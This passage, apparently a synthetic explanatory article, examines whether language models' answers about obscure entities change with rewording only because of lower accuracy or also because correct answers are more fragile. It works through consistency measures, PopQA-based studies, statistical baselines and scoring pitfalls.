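# Do language models' answers about rare entities change with wording because they are less accurate, or also for other reasons?

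## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. It learns from a very large body of text and picks up many facts, so it can answer questions about entities such as people, places and works without looking anything up. When the entity is obscure, its answers are less accurate and tend to change more often when the question is reworded. The lower accuracy may fully explain the more frequent changes. But correct answers about obscure entities may also be more likely than correct answers about famous ones to become wrong when the question is reworded.

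### One fact in three wordings

*Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023) uses Stevie Cameron's occupation as an example. One can ask "What is Stevie Cameron's occupation?", "What does Stevie Cameron earn a living as?" or "What job does Stevie Cameron do?" The correct answer is "journalist". Suppose the name occurs only a few times in a model's training text. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented answers.

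| Pattern | "occupation" | "earn a living" | "job" | Correct answers | Pairs of wordings with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right each time | journalist | journalist | journalist | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Right once | journalist | politician | lawyer | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wrong in the same way | politician | politician | politician | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wrong in different ways | politician | lawyer | actor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

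A *fact* here consists of a subject (Cameron), a relation (occupation) and an answer (journalist). Mallen and colleagues (2022) used this definition in *When Not to Trust Language Models* to build PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They drew facts of 16 relation types from Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, and wrote one question template for each type. Rabinovich and colleagues later added 3 to 10 templates per type by hand, which brought the total to more than 118,000 questions.

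A *paraphrase* is a rewording that keeps the question's meaning, its entity name and its correct answer. The checking instructions in *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reject a rewording that adds a condition or changes a person, place, time or number, but allow changes to word order and style. Software that writes paraphrases sometimes changes the meaning. In an example from Rabinovich and colleagues, a question about the composer of the song "Perfect" became a question about its vocalist. Changing the answer in that case is not an error, so careless paraphrases make models look less consistent than they are.

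*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Mallen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the exact text of an accepted answer, so "film director" passes when the accepted answer is "director". This rule is easy to apply, but its results also depend on wording. In Cameron's case, "reporter" would fail unless the list of accepted answers included it, and a switch from "journalist" to "reporter" would then look like a change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

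*Overall consistency* is how often a model gives the same answer to two paraphrases of a question, whether or not the answer is right. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way to compute it. With *n* wordings of a question there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs with matching answers. A model that answers "politician" to all three wordings of a question therefore scores 100%, even if the answer is wrong. For comparison, the paper also reports scores for a rule that always gives the most common answer for the relation, whatever the subject. The rule was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

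*Consistency given correctness* leaves such cases out. It is the share of the facts a model gets right under one wording that it also gets right under another. If the four rows of the table are four separate facts, accuracy is 4 in 12 and overall consistency is 6 in 12. Consistency given correctness excludes the two rows with no correct answer. Each of the four correct answers can be compared with the answers to the other two wordings of the same question, which makes eight comparisons. In six of them the other answer is also correct, so consistency given correctness is 75%.

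Published studies often measure something slightly different from this quantity. For example, Elazar and colleagues separated the facts that a model got right under at least one wording from those it never got right. For BERT-large, an older model that fills in blanks in sentences, consistency was 65.2% in the first group and 48.1% in the second. But two identical wrong answers still count as agreement in the first group, so the 65.2% includes repeated errors as well as repeated correct answers.

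The choice of measure can reverse a result. In *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) put PopQA questions to Llama-2 models in ten wordings each and scored every answer by its overlap with the correct one. For questions about screenwriters, the spread of those scores grew with popularity, and they concluded that wording matters more for famous subjects. But a fact that a model gets wrong under all ten wordings scores zero each time and so shows no spread. Such facts are most common among rare entities, so the pattern could come from accuracy alone.

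### What makes an entity rare

A few entities are mentioned very often on the web, and a very large number hardly at all. The rarely mentioned ones are called "long-tail" entities because they form a long, low tail on a plot that orders entities from most to least mentioned. There is no agreed point where the tail begins. *TailNLG* (2026), a test set for text about such entities, notes that the term has no accepted definition and identifies them by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity and the number of its Wikipedia pages.

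An entity is rare for a model if it seldom appeared in the model's training text. Few developers publish that text, so most studies use a stand-in, which they call popularity. Mallen and colleagues used the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They said that counting entities in billions of words takes a lot of computation and is error-prone, and that the training text of models such as GPT-3 is not public. In PopQA, monthly views range from 2 to over 15 million.

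In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how common a fact is by counting documents in the training text itself. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is rough. When they read 300 such documents for one set of questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. But it reflects how common the fact is, not just its subject, and even a famous actor's mother may rarely be named in print. When the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, counts of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy.

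Other studies count Wikidata statements, as *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) does. Some combine several signals into one score. *KGHaluBench* (2026), for example, uses page views, links, page length, the number of recorded statements and other signals.

These measures do not agree very well. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.351 between page views and frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put entities in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher mean correlation of 0.70 between a popularity score based on page views and signals of familiarity inside 22 models.

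*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) provides the most direct check of how closely page views track mentions in training data. It counts mentions of 2,000 entities in all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the public training data for OLMo, a family of language models. The average rank correlation between page views and mentions was about 0.76 over the whole set, 0.41 among the most frequently mentioned entities, and 0.10 among the rarest. For people in the rarest group, it was 0.003.

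The design somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the overall correlation and the correlations within each group. For each type of entity, Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. Leaving out the middle raises the overall correlation, and the narrow range within each group lowers the group correlations. It still seems safe to conclude that page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones but are a poor guide to which of two obscure people appears more often in a model's training data. A study that compares the two ends of the scale is therefore more reliable than one that looks for a trend among obscure entities, where a flat line may only mean that page views measure exposure poorly.

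### Popularity and accuracy

It is well established that language models do worse on rare entities. Mallen and colleagues tested ten models on the PopQA question set. On the 4,000 least popular questions, two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) answered 15% and 16% correctly. GPT-3 davinci-003, which is far larger, answered 19% correctly, compared with about 35% for GPT-3 on the whole set. Size helped mostly with popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003 and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model.

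Accuracy also varied by relation. For "country" and "sport", it was high and depended little on popularity, probably because a model can guess a country from the look of a name. Such a guess can be right under every wording, and it will then look like a fact the model knows well.

Kandpal and colleagues found the same relationship when they counted the documents relevant to each question. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. To see whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents. Both versions did badly on questions that had few, so the experiment provides the least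 evidence about rare facts. People who were given the background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, so those questions are not simply harder.

More recent models show the same pattern, with exceptions. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), correct answers made up 5% of the LLaMA-3-8B sample for the least viewed subjects and 52% for the most viewed. Giordano and Razniewski asked models to state everything they knew about an entity and measured what share of a reference collection of facts they stated. For GPT-5.4, the share was 34% for entities with fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, 34% for the middle group, and 47% for the top 5% of entities. DeepSeek V3.2's share rose from 35% in the lowest group to 47% in the highest, while Llama 4 Scout's was about 9% in all three groups.

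GPT-5.4 covered more about popular entities than about rare ones, but it also made more unsupported claims about them. The test includes few, if any, of the rarest entities, because every entity in it had at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of some length.

### Two accounts of the same pattern

In an invented example, a model correctly answers 500 of 1,000 questions about famous entities and 150 of 1,000 about rare ones. When all the questions are reworded, the model still correctly answers 450 of the 500 about famous entities, or 90%. The question is how many of the 150 about rare entities it still answers correctly.

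On the *mirroring account*, answers about rare entities show low consistency only because the model knows fewer facts about them. Its correct answers about rare entities are as stable as its other correct answers, so about 135 of the 150 should stay correct when the question is reworded. On the *fragility account*, correct answers about rare entities also change more often, so the number should be clearly lower, say 90. Both accounts allow for low overall consistency among rare entities, since a model that does not know an answer may well give a different wrong one each time. Overall consistency therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts, but consistency given correctness can in principle. In practice, the comparison needs a baseline, because low accuracy alone can reduce consistency given correctness, by an amount that depends on how correct answers are distributed across the facts.

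Average accuracy can stay the same across wordings even when individual answers change. For example, a model can get 150 rare facts right under each of two wordings, with only 90 facts right under both. Mallen and colleagues tried various templates for PopQA and found their results "fairly robust" to the choice. This is reassuring about the averages, but it doesn't show whether the model got the same facts right under each template.

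The answer affects how far people can rely on a model. If the mirroring account is right, a user only needs to know how often the model is right about entities of this kind. Once an answer has been checked against a reliable record and found correct, there is no special reason to worry that another wording will produce a different one. If the fragility account is right, a single correct answer about a rare entity is weaker evidence of knowledge than a single correct answer about a famous one. A library that tested a question-answering tool with one wording per fact would then overestimate how many of the confirmed rare facts the tool will still get right when readers use their own wording. A wrong answer would also be weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact, since the model may have encoded it, in the sense that it can reproduce it in text like that of its training, and still fail to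 recall it when asked without that context.

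## How much of the link between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic?

Much of the link is arithmetic, at least for overall consistency. Two answers always match if both are correct but often differ if both are wrong, so lower accuracy reduces agreement even if rewording never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A few formulas show how large this effect is and which measure can detect a further effect of rarity.

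### Why overall agreement falls when accuracy falls

Take two wordings of the same question. The answers can match because both are right, or because both are wrong in the same way. Across a set of facts, this gives:

overall agreement = P(both right) + P(both wrong) × wrong-answer agreement

P(both right) is the share of facts that the model gets right under both wordings, and P(both wrong) is the share it gets wrong under both. *Wrong-answer agreement* is the share of this second group for which the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

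Suppose that rewording never changes whether an answer is right, and that wrong answers agree across wordings 30% of the time. A model with 75% accuracy then has an overall agreement of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.825. At 20% accuracy, overall agreement is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.3, or 0.44. In this example, the drop in accuracy alone cuts agreement almost in half.

How much agreement drops as accuracy falls depends on how often wrong answers match each other. If they always matched, overall agreement would be 100% at any accuracy. Wrong answers often match when a relation has few plausible answers. In the tests by Rabinovich and colleagues, for example, all five models had relatively low accuracy but high consistency on questions about religion.

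Wrong answers also match when a model fails in the same way each time. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) found that most open models looked more consistent than GPT-4 on mathematics problems, some of them because they kept producing invalid or incomplete outputs. Studies of rare entities face a similar problem if they count two "I don't know" replies as agreement. A model that gives this reply mostly to questions about rare entities can then look very stable on those questions.

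Some studies compare only whether the two answers are right or wrong and ignore their content. Accuracy affects this measure too. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, calculates how often two observers would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were unrelated. They would agree in this way 90.5% of the time if both were 95% accurate, and about 60% of the time if both were 71.9% accurate. By the same formula, agreement rises again at low accuracy, to 68% when both are 20% accurate, because they are often both wrong.

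Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, report a result that fits this pattern. They counted the questions that a model got right under some wordings and wrong under others. The median share across models was 55% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 6% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The models got most SimpleQA questions wrong under every wording, so the low share is not evidence of stable knowledge.

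### How many correct answers survive a new wording

The formula for consistency given correctness starts from each fact's success rate *p*, the probability that the model answers correctly under a randomly chosen wording. The model's accuracy, *m*, is the mean of *p* over all facts, and E[ ] denotes an average over facts. Suppose we pick two wordings for each fact and that, given *p*, the results under the two wordings are independent.

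1. For a single fact, the chance of a correct answer under the first wording is *p*. The chance of a correct answer under both is *p* × *p*, or *p*².
2. Over all facts, the average chance of a correct first answer is E[*p*], which equals *m*. The average chance of two correct answers is E[*p*²].
3. Consistency given correctness is the second average divided by the first, E[*p*²]/E[*p*].
4. The variance of *p*, written Var(*p*), measures how much success rates differ between facts. It equals E[*p*²] − *m*², so E[*p*²] equals *m*² + Var(*p*). Dividing by *m* gives the final form:

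consistency given correctness = E[*p*²]/E[*p*] = *m* + Var(*p*)/*m*

If the model answers questions about some facts correctly under every wording and questions about the rest correctly under none, every *p* is 1 or 0. Then *p*² equals *p*, and consistency given correctness is 1, however few facts the model gets right. If all facts have the same *p*, the variance is zero and consistency given correctness is *m*, the model's accuracy. A correct answer under one wording then doesn't change the chance of a correct answer under another.

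Researchers can use the formula without knowing *p* for each fact. If a model gets a fact right under *c* of *n* wordings, *c*(*c* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of *p*² for that fact. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on customer-service tasks, uses the general version of this estimate to score how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts. For the answers about Stevie Cameron's occupation, this method gives 75%, the same as counting pairs by hand.

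The independence assumption is reasonable when someone draws both wordings at random from a large pool, but doubtful for a fixed pair of nearly identical wordings, such as "What is Cameron's occupation?" and "What is the occupation of Cameron?" A model often gives both the same answer, so a study using only such pairs will find few broken answers.

### An example with 3,000 facts per group

The table applies both formulas to three invented groups of 3,000 facts. The first group contains facts about popular entities. The second and third contain facts about rare entities, the second as the mirroring account describes them and the third as the fragility account does. Wrong-answer agreement is 0.3 in all three groups.

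| Group | Facts with *p* = 1 | Facts with *p* = 0.5 | Facts with *p* = 0 | Accuracy | Consistency given correctness | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 2,100 | 300 | 600 | 0.75 | 0.967 | 0.79 |
| Rare, mirroring | 560 | 80 | 2,360 | 0.20 | 0.967 | 0.43 |
| Rare, fragility | 300 | 600 | 2,100 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

In the popular group, the model answers 2,100 + 150 facts correctly on average under one wording, so accuracy is 2,250/3,000, or 0.75. A fact with *p* = 0.5 has a one-in-four chance of two correct answers, so the model gets 2,100 + 75 facts right under both wordings on average. Consistency given correctness is therefore 2,175/2,250, or 0.967. The model gets 600 + 75 facts wrong under both wordings, which is 0.225 of the total. Two wrong answers match with probability 0.3, so overall agreement is 0.725 + 0.225 × 0.3, or about 0.79.

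Overall agreement is lower for rare entities by 0.36 under the mirroring account and by 0.42 under the fragility account, so lower accuracy alone explains almost nine tenths of the larger drop. The remaining difference of 0.06 is easy to miss. If wrong-answer agreement in the fragile group were 0.375 instead of 0.3, its overall agreement would be 0.43, the same as under the mirroring account.

The two accounts differ clearly in consistency given correctness. Under either account, the model answers 600 rare facts correctly with the first wording. With a second wording, it gets about 20 of those wrong under the mirroring account and about 150 wrong under the fragility account.

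The number of wordings also affects the score, so scores from studies that use different numbers are not directly comparable. If a fact has to be right under five wordings instead of two, the share of correct answers that pass falls to 0.94 for the popular group, 0.94 for the rare group under mirroring and 0.53 for the rare group under fragility. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA-65B's answers matched in 71% of pairs of wordings. The model was 75% accurate with the original wording but got only 43% of facts right under every wording.

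### Low accuracy and lucky answers

Consistency given correctness still depends partly on accuracy. The formula never gives a result below *m*, because a variance cannot be negative. In the example, the popular group could not score below 0.75, whereas the rare groups could fall to 0.20. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares models before and after compression, derives limits that hold even without independence. Two wordings that are each 75% accurate must both be correct on at least 50% of the facts, while two that are each 20% accurate need not both be correct on any.

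One remedy is to express the score's distance above *m* as a fraction of the distance from *m* to 1. This gives Var(*p*)/(*m*(1 − *m*)). When both wordings are equally accurate, this equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. In the example, kappa is 0.87 for the popular group. For the rare group, it is 0.96 under mirroring and 0.69 under fragility.

The two rare groups still differ, but rare facts under the mirroring account now look *more* stable than popular ones. If kappa were 0.87 for rare facts too, their consistency given correctness would be 0.89, not 0.967. A study that found a drop from 0.967 to 0.90 could therefore support either account, depending on the benchmark, while a drop to 0.75 would point to fragility on either benchmark. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which applies kappa to the errors of people and image classifiers, warns that kappa "corrects for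 accuracy but is not independent from it". It makes sense to report both kappa and consistency given correctness alongside accuracy.

Guessing causes a bigger problem. Suppose a model knows 70% of facts about popular entities and 10% of those about rare ones, and answers every known fact correctly under every wording. It guesses the rest, with an independent 10% chance of being right under each wording. Consistency given correctness is then 0.96 for popular entities and 0.57 for rare ones, because lucky guesses make up 4% of the correct answers in the first group and 47% in the second.

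This is an example of regression to the mean. A group selected for one good result includes some cases that were merely lucky, and these tend to do worse the next time. The more of these cases the group includes, the larger the drop.

A study can reduce the problem by selecting facts with some wordings and testing them with others. In the guessing example, if the study keeps only facts that the model gets right under two wordings, the success rate on a third is 0.996 for popular facts and 0.93 for rare ones, so the gap shrinks from 39 percentage points to 7. In the earlier example, where rare facts really are fragile, the gap shrinks only from 22 points to 15.

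Selection also removes fragile facts. Of the 600 facts with *p* = 0.5 in the fragile group, the model would answer only about 150 correctly under both of two wordings, so a strict selection rule will make fragility look lower than it is. Selection also doesn't remove default answers, since a model that answers "politician" for everyone is right about real politicians under every wording.

### Random variation in the answers

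Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the answer can change even when the question stays the same. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs on creative tasks to differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. Researchers who ask a question only once in each wording can mistake this variation for an effect of wording.

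Experiments that change one detail of a question have a similar problem. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, compared with 14.1% when a sentence was only paraphrased. On its own, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias. The paper also recommends using paraphrases that change about as many words as the edit under study, because larger edits are likely to change more answers.

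The effect of rewording a question should be measured against the effect of asking it again in the same words. Let *q* be the chance of a correct answer to one fact under one particular wording, so that *p* is the average of *q* over the wordings of that fact. Among correct answers, the share that stay correct is E[*q*²]/*m* when the same wording is repeated and E[*p*²]/*m* when a new wording is used. The difference between these shares is the average variance of *q* across the wordings of a fact, divided by *m*. Only this part of the loss comes from the wording. If 80% of correct answers stay correct after a repeat and 75% after a rewording, the change in wording accounts for 5 of the 25 points lost. To test the fragility account, a study has to compare this difference for rare and popular entities.

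Faghih and colleagues ran this kind of baseline on four models, with seven wordings per question and five samples of each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated answers. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model was right only about 1% of the time, so there were few correct answers that a new wording could turn into wrong ones. They did not divide the questions by popularity, so the experiment shows that wording has an effect of its own, but not whether that effect is larger for rare entities.

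Many studies avoid the problem by using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, correctness still differed by 0.2% to 4.9% between repeated runs because of small variations in the software that runs the models. But greedy decoding also repeats lucky guesses, so an answer that stays the same ten times under one wording may still be a guess that another wording would change.

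Using only a few wordings adds a different kind of noise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that observed rates differ between tasks partly by chance, even if the true rates are identical. This adds E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*n* to the variance of the observed rates. If a study with five wordings treated the observed share of correct answers, *c*/*n*, as *p* and squared it, the fragile group's consistency would come out as 0.80 instead of 0.75, and the popular group's as 0.973 instead of 0.967. The mistake would hide part of the difference between the groups. The estimate based on *c*(*c* − 1) does not have this bias.

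### Faulty paraphrases and strict scoring

If one paraphrase in ten changed the meaning of the question, and the model's answer to it always counted as wrong, a consistency of 0.967 would fall to 0.87. Such faults would not by themselves create a gap between rare and popular entities if they were equally common in both groups. But software that rewrites questions may garble unfamiliar names more often, so a study should check the paraphrases separately for each group. Faghih and colleagues had language models check each rewording against the original, and human annotators agreed with the result for 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs.

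Handwritten templates avoid many of these errors, but some templates suit certain facts badly. Hagström and colleagues examined ParaRel, the set of paraphrased statements that Elazar and colleagues had used to measure consistency. One template produced the awkward sentence "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". All the models they tested were less consistent on sentences like this.

Hagström and colleagues also found entries with more than one correct answer. The set listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD, a games console, so a model that switched between them would lose points without making an error. Elsewhere, the list of possible answers contained both "Glasgow" and "Scotland", and exact matching accepted only one of them. They removed the duplicates, which reduced the set from 23,097 facts to 21,830. They also dropped the relation "official language" because 280 of its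 900 entries were duplicates.

Scoring can have an even larger effect. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six question sets, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored most answers by fixed rules and also asked another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the fixed rule counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Under this rule, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005.

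Older models showed the same contrast. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018. Fixed rules can also work well if they recognise different forms of the same answer. On mathematics problems, a rule that treated equivalent expressions as equal gave results about as stable as the language-model judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. Their evidence is strong for total accuracy but weaker for individual facts, because gains and losses can cancel out in a total. They had three students mark a sample of answers by hand, covering 50 questions from each of six sets, with all 12 templates. All 12 answers got the same verdict for 88% of SimpleQA questions, but for only 73% of questions across the six sets. So even with human scoring, more than a quarter of the questions had both right and wrong answers.

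The 88% for SimpleQA is weak evidence about rare facts. It includes questions that the model got wrong every time. Also, the templates for this set only changed the introductory sentence before the question, such as an invitation to think carefully, and never reworded the question itself. This is a much milder test than asking what someone "earns a living as" instead of their "occupation".

The large figures for multiple-choice questions do not apply to PopQA, since its scoring rule does not compare the probabilities of fixed options. The likely error there is rejecting a correct answer because it is missing from the accepted list, as in the "reporter" example. If the rule rejects one correct answer in ten at random, consistency given correctness falls by a tenth. Lists of accepted names may well be shorter for obscure entities, which would make answers about them look more sensitive to wording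 than they are.

A language-model judge can accept synonyms, but its verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded these instructions and found that the verdicts changed, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Combining verdicts from several versions of the instructions made the results more stable. A study of rare entities should also give the judge the full list of accepted answers and have people check a sample of its decisions, since the judge may have little information about those entities.

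### Different relations in each group

Popular and rare entities often differ in the kinds of questions people ask about them. Suppose that 95% of correct answers about countries and 70% of correct answers about film directors stay correct when the question is reworded, regardless of the entity's popularity. If countries supply 80% of the correct answers in the popular group and 20% in the rare group, with film directors supplying the rest, consistency given correctness is 0.90 for the popular group and 0.75 for the rare group. This 15-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of questions.

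The remedy is to compare rare and popular entities within each relation and then average the differences, with the same weights for both groups. The effect of popularity also varies by relation, as Mallen and colleagues found, so a single estimate for all relations would hide these differences. When Rabinovich and colleagues predicted whether Flan-UL2 would answer correctly, taking the consistency of its answers into account, greater popularity raised the odds for questions about capitals but had no clear effect for questions about sports.

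### Estimating the spread of success rates

Comparing within relations leaves fewer facts in each comparison, and rare entities already supply few correct answers. A statistical model can pool the information. In a *beta-binomial model*, each fact has its own probability *p* of being answered correctly, drawn from a beta distribution whose shape is set by two parameters, *a* and *b*. The mean of *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and consistency given correctness is (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1). When both parameters are well below 1, most facts have a *p* close to 0 or 1, as they would if the language model had either stored a fact or not.

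Results from a related problem suggest that a single curve may be too simple. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) had groups of language models judge the same items and counted the correct verdicts. The counts peaked near none and near all, while a single shared success rate would have produced one peak in between, so the paper fits a mixture of beta-binomial models. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model often fails every attempt at a problem. An earlier method had to sort success rates into bins to handle the resulting rates of zero. With rare facts, these zeros will make up most of the data.

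More complex statistical models also need more wordings. Two wordings per question are enough to estimate E[*p*²]. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) analyses a beta-binomial model with two classes of items, which could represent known and unknown facts. It shows that three or fewer repeated judgments per item cannot determine the model's four unknown quantities, and its proof that they can be determined assumes at least five. In the question set by Rabinovich and colleagues, director questions have 11 wordings each, but "capital of" questions have only four.

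A *mixed-effects logistic model* can account for the other differences together. It predicts the odds of a correct answer from the relation, the wording and the entity's popularity, with a separate term for each fact. The model must let the spread of these fact terms, as well as the average odds, vary with popularity. An effect on the average alone would only confirm that language models know less about rare entities. A smaller spread for facts about rare entities would mean that fewer of them are clearly known or clearly unknown, as the fragility account predicts.

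## Do accuracy and consistency rise and fall together when all answers are counted?

Accuracy and consistency usually rise and fall together across questions and across relations. A model is more often right on questions it answers the same way in every wording, and relations with high accuracy tend to have high consistency. Across models the correlation is much weaker, and the most consistent model is often not the most accurate.

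### The PopQA-TP experiment

Rabinovich and colleagues published the most detailed analysis of the link between accuracy and consistency in 2023. Their dataset, PopQA-TP, extends PopQA and has 118,643 questions about 14,267 facts. About half of the questions are about film directors, producers and screenwriters, because those relations have many subjects and many wordings per fact. Questions about someone's mother cover only 187 subjects.

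The five models tested are open, have 7 to 20 billion parameters, and are all old by now. Flan-T5-XXL, Flan-UL2 and MT0-XXL are encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network reads the question and another writes the answer. MPT-Instruct2 and GPT-NeoX are decoder-only models, which continue the text they receive. All five used greedy decoding.

In this experiment, Rabinovich and colleagues measured consistency by how similar the answers were in meaning, not by the share that matched. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. Identical answers score 1, while "politician" and "german politician" score 0.70. A set of answers that named Cotonou, Bamako and Abidjan as the capital of Benin scored 0.521, so a middling score can mean that the model gave different answers of the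 same kind.

The consistency score can also fall when every answer is correct. In *popqa tp*, the public version of the data, the accepted occupations for Fred C. Newmeyer include "director", "producer" and "actor", so a model that switched between them would get a lower consistency score.

Average consistency ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 across relations. Relations with higher accuracy generally had higher consistency, although religion, as noted earlier, was an exception. Rabinovich and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to the number of plausible answers, which is small for colours and sports but very large for directors. Some of the correlation across relations therefore reflects how easy the answers are to guess.

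Between models, however, the more accurate ones were less consistent. MPT-Instruct2 answered 22.4% of the original questions correctly and GPT-NeoX 18.4%. The three encoder-decoder models answered 9% to 13% correctly but were more consistent.

### Predicting which answers are right

Rabinovich and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict whether a model would answer each original PopQA question correctly. The regression had four inputs:

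- the logarithm of the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page;
- the consistency of the answers to all wordings of the question;
- certainty, which is the similarity of ten answers sampled at random for the original wording;
- the relation, such as "capital" or "sport".

It also allowed the effects of popularity, consistency and certainty to differ between relations. The table shows how well various combinations of inputs predicted whether Flan-UL2's answers were correct, measured by McFadden's pseudo-R². This is 0 if the regression does no better than assigning every question the same chance of a correct answer. Values above 0.2 count as a very good fit.

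| Inputs | All relations | Relations with accuracy above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.264 | 0.164 |
| Certainty | 0.328 | 0.156 |
| Consistency and certainty | 0.352 | 0.196 |
| Consistency, certainty and popularity | 0.362 | 0.207 |
| Consistency, certainty and relation | 0.442 | 0.298 |
| All four | 0.479 | 0.344 |

Consistency is a useful predictor, but over all relations certainty is a better one, and it requires no rewording. Adding consistency to certainty raises the pseudo-R² only from 0.328 to 0.352. Much of the information gained by rewording a question can also be gained by asking it several times in the same wording. Consistency adds somewhat more among relations with accuracy above 10%, where it raises the pseudo-R² from 0.156 to 0.196.

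Even the regression with all four inputs is only modestly better than always predicting that Flan-UL2 will answer wrong. Flan-UL2 got so many questions wrong that this prediction would be right 87.4% of the time. The regression was right for 91.5% of the questions held back from the fitting.

Popularity seems to add little, 0.010 without the relation and 0.037 with it. The second figure is larger partly because the regression can then fit a separate popularity effect for each of the 16 relations. Neither figure measures the whole effect of popularity on accuracy. If models answer questions about popular subjects more consistently and with more certainty, those two inputs already contain some of the information in page views.

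Consistency predicted correct answers for both the "capital" and "sport" relations, but page views clearly predicted them only for "capital". An increase of one standard deviation in log page views multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.64 for capitals (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.10) and by 0.94 for sports (0.77 to 1.15). The odds ratios for consistency were 2.68 for capitals and 1.82 for sports. The paper labels its figures for these relations as coefficients, but they only make sense as odds ratios, since the confidence intervals of the non-significant ones include 1 and not 0.

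Other relations and models differed even more. In the full results for MPT-Instruct2, the same increase in popularity multiplied the odds by about 21 for directors and by 1.07 for countries.

The result for capitals is not evidence of fragility, because both accounts predict that popularity will still matter after the regression takes consistency into account. In the invented groups of 3,000 facts, accuracy is 75% for popular entities and 20% for rare ones. Even when two wordings produce the same answer, that answer is correct more often for popular entities (91% of the time) than for rare ones (45% under the mirroring account and 40% under the fragility account).

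The design has two further limits. First, the consistency score includes the answer whose correctness the regression predicts, so a change in that one answer can alter both the predictor and the outcome. A "capital of" question has four wordings and so six pairs of answers, three of which include the answer to the original question. For director questions, 10 of the 55 pairs include it. Second, the regression has no term that lets the effect of consistency vary with popularity, so it cannot show whether agreement is a weaker sign of correctness for rare entities.

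Rabinovich and colleagues also do not report how consistency varies with popularity. Their appendix plots accuracy against popularity, consistency and certainty, but not consistency against popularity. Researchers cannot calculate this relationship from the public data alone, because *popqa tp* contains no model answers or page views. But it gives each question's PopQA identification number, so they could add the popularity scores and run the models again.

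### The same questions with newer models

Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, used part of PopQA-TP to test four somewhat newer models. They selected 5,518 facts with many wordings and asked the models about each fact in five wordings. The director, producer and screenwriter questions also total 5,518, so the sample seems to consist entirely of difficult questions about films and similar works.

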